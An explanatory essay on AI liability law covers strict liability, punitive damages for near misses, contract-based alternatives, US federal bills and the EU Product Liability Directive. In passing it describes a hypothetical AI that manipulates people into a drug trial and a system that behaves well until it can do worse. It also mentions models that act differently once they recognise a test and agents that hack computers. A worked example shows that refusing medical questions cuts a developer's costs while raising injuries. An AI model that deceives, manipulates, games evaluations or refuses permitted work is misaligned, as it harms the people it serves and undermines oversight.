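If the company is liable only for faults it knows about, it does best by not testing. Under strict liability, it is liable whether or not it knew, and testing saves it $13 million. Negligence law falls between the two, because a court can decide that a careful company would have run the test. That is harder to show in a field where companies are still working out which tests to run.

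Liability can also discourage companies from recording safety problems in writing. Suppose an engineer writes that a safeguard fails in 5 per cent of trials, and the company releases the model anyway. The note helps colleagues fix the safeguard, but in court it is evidence that the company knew about the failures. Lawyers may therefore tell engineers to discuss such problems by phone. Strict liability weakens the incentive to avoid written records, because victims no longer have to prove what the company knew, but the note could still support punitive damages.

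A legislature could also require the records. A House discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would make large frontier developers publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. Developers that didn't comply would face civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

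Liability can also affect when a company releases a model. Courts in negligence cases rarely ask whether a company should have released a model at all, just as they don't ask whether a driver needed a heavy SUV. Weil argues that the responsible choice may be to wait until safeguards improve. Strict liability would give a company more reason to wait, but the company might still hurry if it expected a rival to release first.

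Refusing to answer is often the easiest way for a developer to avoid damages. Suppose users ask a model a million medical questions a year. They would suffer 1,000 injuries if they relied on their own judgement, but 300 if the model answered. Each injury costs $10,000.

If the developer had to pay for the 300 injuries, each question would cost it $3 on average. Users would pay $3 to avoid an expected loss of $10. But most of them pay a flat monthly fee or nothing, so one more question brings in no money, and the developer saves $3 million by refusing to answer any of the questions. Injuries then rise by 700, and the users who got no answer have no claim against the developer.

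This is the strongest form of the original argument as applied to AI models. Competition limits the effect, because people will leave a model that refuses too often. The developer could also charge separately for medical advice and include the cost of compensation in the price. But a law that removed the developer's liability for these answers would need another way to make it reduce the remaining 300 injuries.

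### The bill and the saving

A developer's total liability affects whether it releases a model. Its incentive to make the model safer depends on how much a safety improvement would reduce that liability. Suppose a model causes $100 million of harm a year, and a $30 million fix would halve that harm.

| Rule | Bill without the fix | Bill with the fix | Saving | Worth fixing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
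| Developer pays for all harm | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Developer pays for 20% of harm | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | No |
| Developer pays a flat levy | $100 million | $100 million | $0 | No |
| Liability has a $40 million cap | $40 million | $40 million | $0 | No |
| Developer pays for all harm and receives a fixed $60 million grant | $40 million | $10 million surplus | $50 million | Yes |

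The cap and the grant both reduce the original bill to $40 million, but only the grant leaves the developer a reason to make the fix. A government that wanted to encourage a useful model could therefore subsidise it instead of limiting its maker's liability. The grant would have to depend on evidence of the model's benefits, since otherwise anyone could release a dangerous model and collect the money.

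Even full liability gives a company too little reason to do research that also helps its competitors. Suppose a $30 million study would prevent each of five companies from causing $10 million of harm. The study would prevent $50 million of harm in total, but a company that pays for it and publishes the results saves only $10 million in liability. Weil accepts that safety research is partly a public good, and suggests prizes and government subsidies as well as liability.

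### Damages that no company could pay

Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. At the $11.3 million per death that federal researchers use for road crashes, the harm would be $11.3 trillion. If the company responsible could raise $200 billion from all its assets and insurance, it would go bankrupt after paying for less than 2 per cent of the harm.

The company is judgment-proof for the rest, which affects its decisions long before any disaster. If the catastrophe has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $1.13 billion a year, but the company's expected payment is only $20 million.

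A safety measure that cost $100 million a year and halved the chance of the catastrophe would prevent $565 million of expected harm. It would save the company only $10 million in expected legal costs, so a company that considered only those costs would not adopt it. Another measure might limit the deaths to 100,000 without changing the chance of the catastrophe. The harm would still be $1.13 trillion, more than five times what the company could pay, so this measure would not reduce the company's expected legal costs.

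A smaller company has even less to lose. If a start-up with $1 billion ran the same risk, its expected payment would be $100,000 a year. A large developer might therefore move its most dangerous work into a separate company with few assets, unless the law made the parent company pay.

Someone who uses a model to attack a power grid is usually judgment-proof too, meaning unable to pay for the damage. The Institute for Law & AI therefore recommends that developers and some deployers (businesses that use the models) be strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Victims could then sue a richer defendant, but even that defendant could not pay damages of $11.3 trillion.

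Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the largest sum insurers could cover. Regulators would first have to estimate the greatest harm each model could cause. Some insurers already exclude AI from ordinary policies. The worst catastrophes might also leave no working courts to enforce liability, or nobody left to sue.

### Weil's case for punitive damages

Weil would have courts treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Developers would be strictly liable for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. To deal with harms too large for anyone to pay for, Weil would add punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

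Weil gives the example of an AI system that has to recruit people for a drug trial. Honest recruitment goes badly, so the system manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted this. A system with the same fault but a better understanding of its situation might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something far worse. Weil would make the company pay for both the injuries and the uninsurable risk they revealed.

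The size of the award depends on how often such near misses happen. If there are N near misses for every catastrophe, the award for each must cover one Nth of the catastrophe's cost. The table continues the example of a company with $200 billion and an $11.3 trillion catastrophe.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Chance of a near miss each year | Award needed for each | Share of the catastrophic risk the company pays for |
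|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | $1.13 trillion | 18% |
| 100 | 1% | $113 billion | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% | $11.3 billion | 100% |

The company can pay the full award if there are at least 57 near misses for each catastrophe. Weil also warns that punitive damages are less effective when near misses are few. With 1,000 near misses, they can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but with only 10 they probably can't deter the most extreme risks. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as the FDA does for drugs.

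Critics object that strict liability would slow innovation. Weil replies that developers and their customers will go ahead whenever the benefits exceed the expected harm, and should hesitate when they don't. This assumes that they collect the benefits, but nobody pays a developer when its model prevents injuries to strangers (premise 3). The reply is therefore convincing for added harms but weaker for replacement errors. Weil's strict liability would cover the harms that make frontier AI abnormally dangerous, so this weakness matters mainly if courts count an ordinary wrong answer among them.

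Another objection is that courts can't measure the risk of something that has never happened. A jury that put the chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000 would multiply the award by ten. Weil accepts that courts would need better estimates and wants safety researchers to develop them.

American constitutional law is a further obstacle. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be lawful. If a near miss caused $10 million of injuries, an award of $11.3 billion would be 1,130 times the compensation. An award on that scale would be new, although Weil calls punitive damages a well-established tool. A statute could at least give companies advance notice of such awards.

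Punitive damages would also reward a developer for having fewer near misses, whether or not the chance of catastrophe fell. The best way to have fewer is to fix the underlying fault, but a company would save just as much by training a model only to avoid small, visible misbehavior, or by hiding an incident. A company facing an $11.3 billion award for $10 million of injuries would have a very strong reason to hide the incident. The proposal would work much better with compulsory incident reporting and outside investigators.

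Developers might also move to a country with weaker rules. Weil replies that they would still be liable for injuries in countries with strict rules, though a court can't easily collect from a company that has no assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments.

### Ball's case for contracts

Ball observes that American innovation has often flourished where liability was limited, citing COVID-19 vaccines, rocket launches and the internet. Waymo, by contrast, built its service without such protection. Ball doesn't think AI developers can simply defend their present position, because judges created most of modern product liability without a legislative vote and could extend it to AI in the same way.

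In a two-part essay from early 2025, he suggests relying mainly on contracts to assign liability. AI systems acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate terms for each use. A developer might promise a florist generous compensation for errors and offer a hospital much less. Legislators could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish information about their models' reliability and security. In return, participating developers would be protected from tort claims.

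Contracts could work well for allocating liability when a model replaces a human worker and its errors harm the customer who bought it. A business that replaces its bookkeeper with a model can compare their error rates and negotiate with the developer over who pays for the remaining mistakes. The price would then reflect the model's safety advantage, and no jury would have to assess it.

A reader replied that the essay missed the central question of what happens to people who have no contract with the developer. If an agent breaks into a supplier's computers, the supplier never agreed to any terms with the developer. The reader argued that leaving the loss with the supplier is also a policy choice, and a bad one, because a careless developer could have prevented the loss much more easily than the supplier could. Ball's plan allows contracts to include compensation for third parties, but the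 developer and its customer have little reason to offer much unless those third parties could otherwise sue them.

Lawsuits are also expensive, which Ball counts in favour of contracts. The reader answered that the expense hurts injured people more than it hurts developers, and that the solution is to make courts cheaper.

Ball and Weil disagree less about catastrophes than about everyday harm. Ball says contracts would not deal with something like an accidental pandemic. He also thinks liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent such disasters, because managers tend to ignore extreme risks. If he is right, Weil's punitive damages would have more effect than damages after a catastrophe, because managers would see other companies paying them.

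Ball and Weil disagree about whether liability rules for nuclear power are a good model for AI. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the liability of American nuclear plants and helps victims to recover damages. Ball thinks a similar collective insurance scheme may eventually suit AI. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate people, not to prevent the accident. He adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but that nobody can yet write rules that would make a much more powerful AI system safe.

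### Protection for developers that meet a standard

Ball also describes two compromises in which meeting a safety standard would protect a developer from liability. In the first, a regulator like the FDA, or a private body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, would set compulsory rules, and developers that followed them would have little or no liability. In the second, the industry or a standards body would write voluntary best practices, and following them would protect a company from suits. A start-up with a better idea could ignore the best practices and rely on its insurance instead.

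A safety standard that a frontier AI developer knows in advance would encourage it to invest early but give it no legal reason to exceed the standard, as in Dawid and Muehlheusser's model of self-driving cars.

Anthropic took a similar position on SB 1047, proposing in a letter to California legislators that a developer share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices in a way that contributed to the disaster. Weil replied that Anthropic itself had described AI safety as a young field in which best practices are still a subject of research. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, a developer can follow every recommended practice and still release a dangerous one. Weil would rather make developers pay for the harm however careful they were, because they know their systems better than any regulator.

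This objection is much stronger for new harms that AI adds than for errors it makes in work people already do. An auditor could give a model and a group of doctors the same 10,000 medical questions, count the dangerous answers, and protect the developer from liability only if the model did clearly better. There is no such comparison for loss of control, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently afterwards. A legislature could therefore limit liability for particular kinds of work where a model has passed an audit, and leave developers fully liable for everything else.

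The auditors would need to be independent of the companies that paid them. Ball worries about political pressure on a central regulator and expects courts to erode the limits of any protection, as they did with earlier limits on liability.

### American law in December 2026

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But it isn't clear that existing law makes them liable. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that the division of responsibility between AI companies and users remains unsettled (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

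The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is difficult when an AI agent acts by itself. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, was more hopeful about civil suits. He told senators that state tort law was flexible enough to cover new cases but still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Strict liability would apply to deaths and serious physical injuries connected with AI cyberattacks, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

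Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system acted autonomously, which closes one possible gap in liability. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, two technology industry groups objected that the bill was premature and said they expected it to increase liability.

The best-known suits so far concern chatbots and teenagers. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court let the case continue and accepted that the app could be a product, since the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The parents of another teenager, Adam Raine,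 sued OpenAI on similar grounds in 2025.

A developer could argue that its chatbot also comforts many lonely or distressed people who would otherwise have nobody to talk to. In a design case, the court would compare the chatbot with a safer chatbot rather than with a friend or a therapist. The argument would therefore count for little if a cheap safeguard could have protected the teenager without making the chatbot less helpful to anyone else.

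The federal bills don't use a human comparison either. The table includes a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI.

| Proposal | When the developer would be liable | Comparison with a human? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | For defective design, inadequate warnings and some other defects | No, with a better design | In the Senate since September 2025 |
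| Hawley–Murphy bill on AI agents | If it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack | Only in extending a law written for human hackers | Announced in autumn 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | For harm its agents cause, even if it took reasonable care | No | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Not yet clear, but it would have to design models to prevent catastrophic risks | None in the reported terms | No text by mid-September 2026 |
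| Future of Life Institute model bill | For catastrophic harm, even if it took reasonable care | No | Offered to states in July 2026 |

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley wrote the AI LEAD Act. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, it uses the familiar test of a reasonable alternative design for design defects. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a deployer could be liable for misusing or altering a system, but could ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available and solvent. A victim might therefore still be able to sue the deployer if the developer could not pay damages.

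Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. At a 2026 hearing on a later bill, Hawley said that AI agents are products and that whoever makes a product recklessly should pay for the damage. That is a good answer when an agent shuts down a hospital's computers, but it doesn't address a medical model that makes fewer mistakes than doctors do.

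The later bill, which Hawley wrote with Senator Chris Murphy, would amend the federal hacking law. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face a "should have known" standard, which would give them less reason to avoid testing. The bill deals almost entirely with harms that AI adds, so it would do little to discourage models that replace human error.

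Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is broader. Wu (2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. If it imposed strict liability for every harm that agents cause, a developer would pay for an agent's ordinary mistakes as well as its break-ins, while a person doing the same work would pay only for negligence. An agent only slightly more careful than the person could then cost more to use. Congress could avoid this by limiting strict liability to harms beyond those the person would cause, or by holding the person's employer to the same rule.

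The Future of Life Institute's bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their models, while everyday errors would be left to existing law. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says this would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. The bill would also cancel contracts that pass the developer's liability to others, but a catastrophe could still cost far more than the developer could pay.

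According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the Senate duty-of-care draft would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Prevention would therefore not depend only on the threat of damages. The draft would also override state AI laws. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating it with Democrat Amy Klobuchar in September.

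Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they plan bills on independent testing of advanced AI and on consumer protection, and may clarify when AI companies are liable. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee had already published a plan for catastrophic risks on the day the CLAIM Act draft came out, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Any bill will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Statements by his officials suggest that a liability bill may have a better chance than new safety rules, but the officials were defending existing law rather than asking for a stricter one.

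### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further than Congress. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove the damage, a defect and the causal link between them, but not that the company was careless.

Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive doesn't require a comparison with human performance, though a judge could consider one when deciding what people may expect of a machine that does a person's job. A product isn't defective merely because a better one is on sale, so releasing a safer model doesn't automatically make a developer's previous model defective. This should reduce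 developers' fear that improvements will be used against them in court.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. A patient injured by an AI system's error could have a claim, but a company that lost money because of faulty code would generally have to rely on its contract or on national law instead.

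Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer doesn't comply. They can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. These rules help people who can't afford to have a model examined, and developers benefit less from missing records. If a hacker exploits a defect, the developer still owes the victim full compensation.

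Developers can still avoid liability for a defect that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed, unless the member state has removed this defence. It would rarely help with a wrong dose or a known software bug. It could help a frontier AI developer whose model got out of control in a way that no existing test could have predicted, but the argument for relief from liability is weakest for added harms like this.
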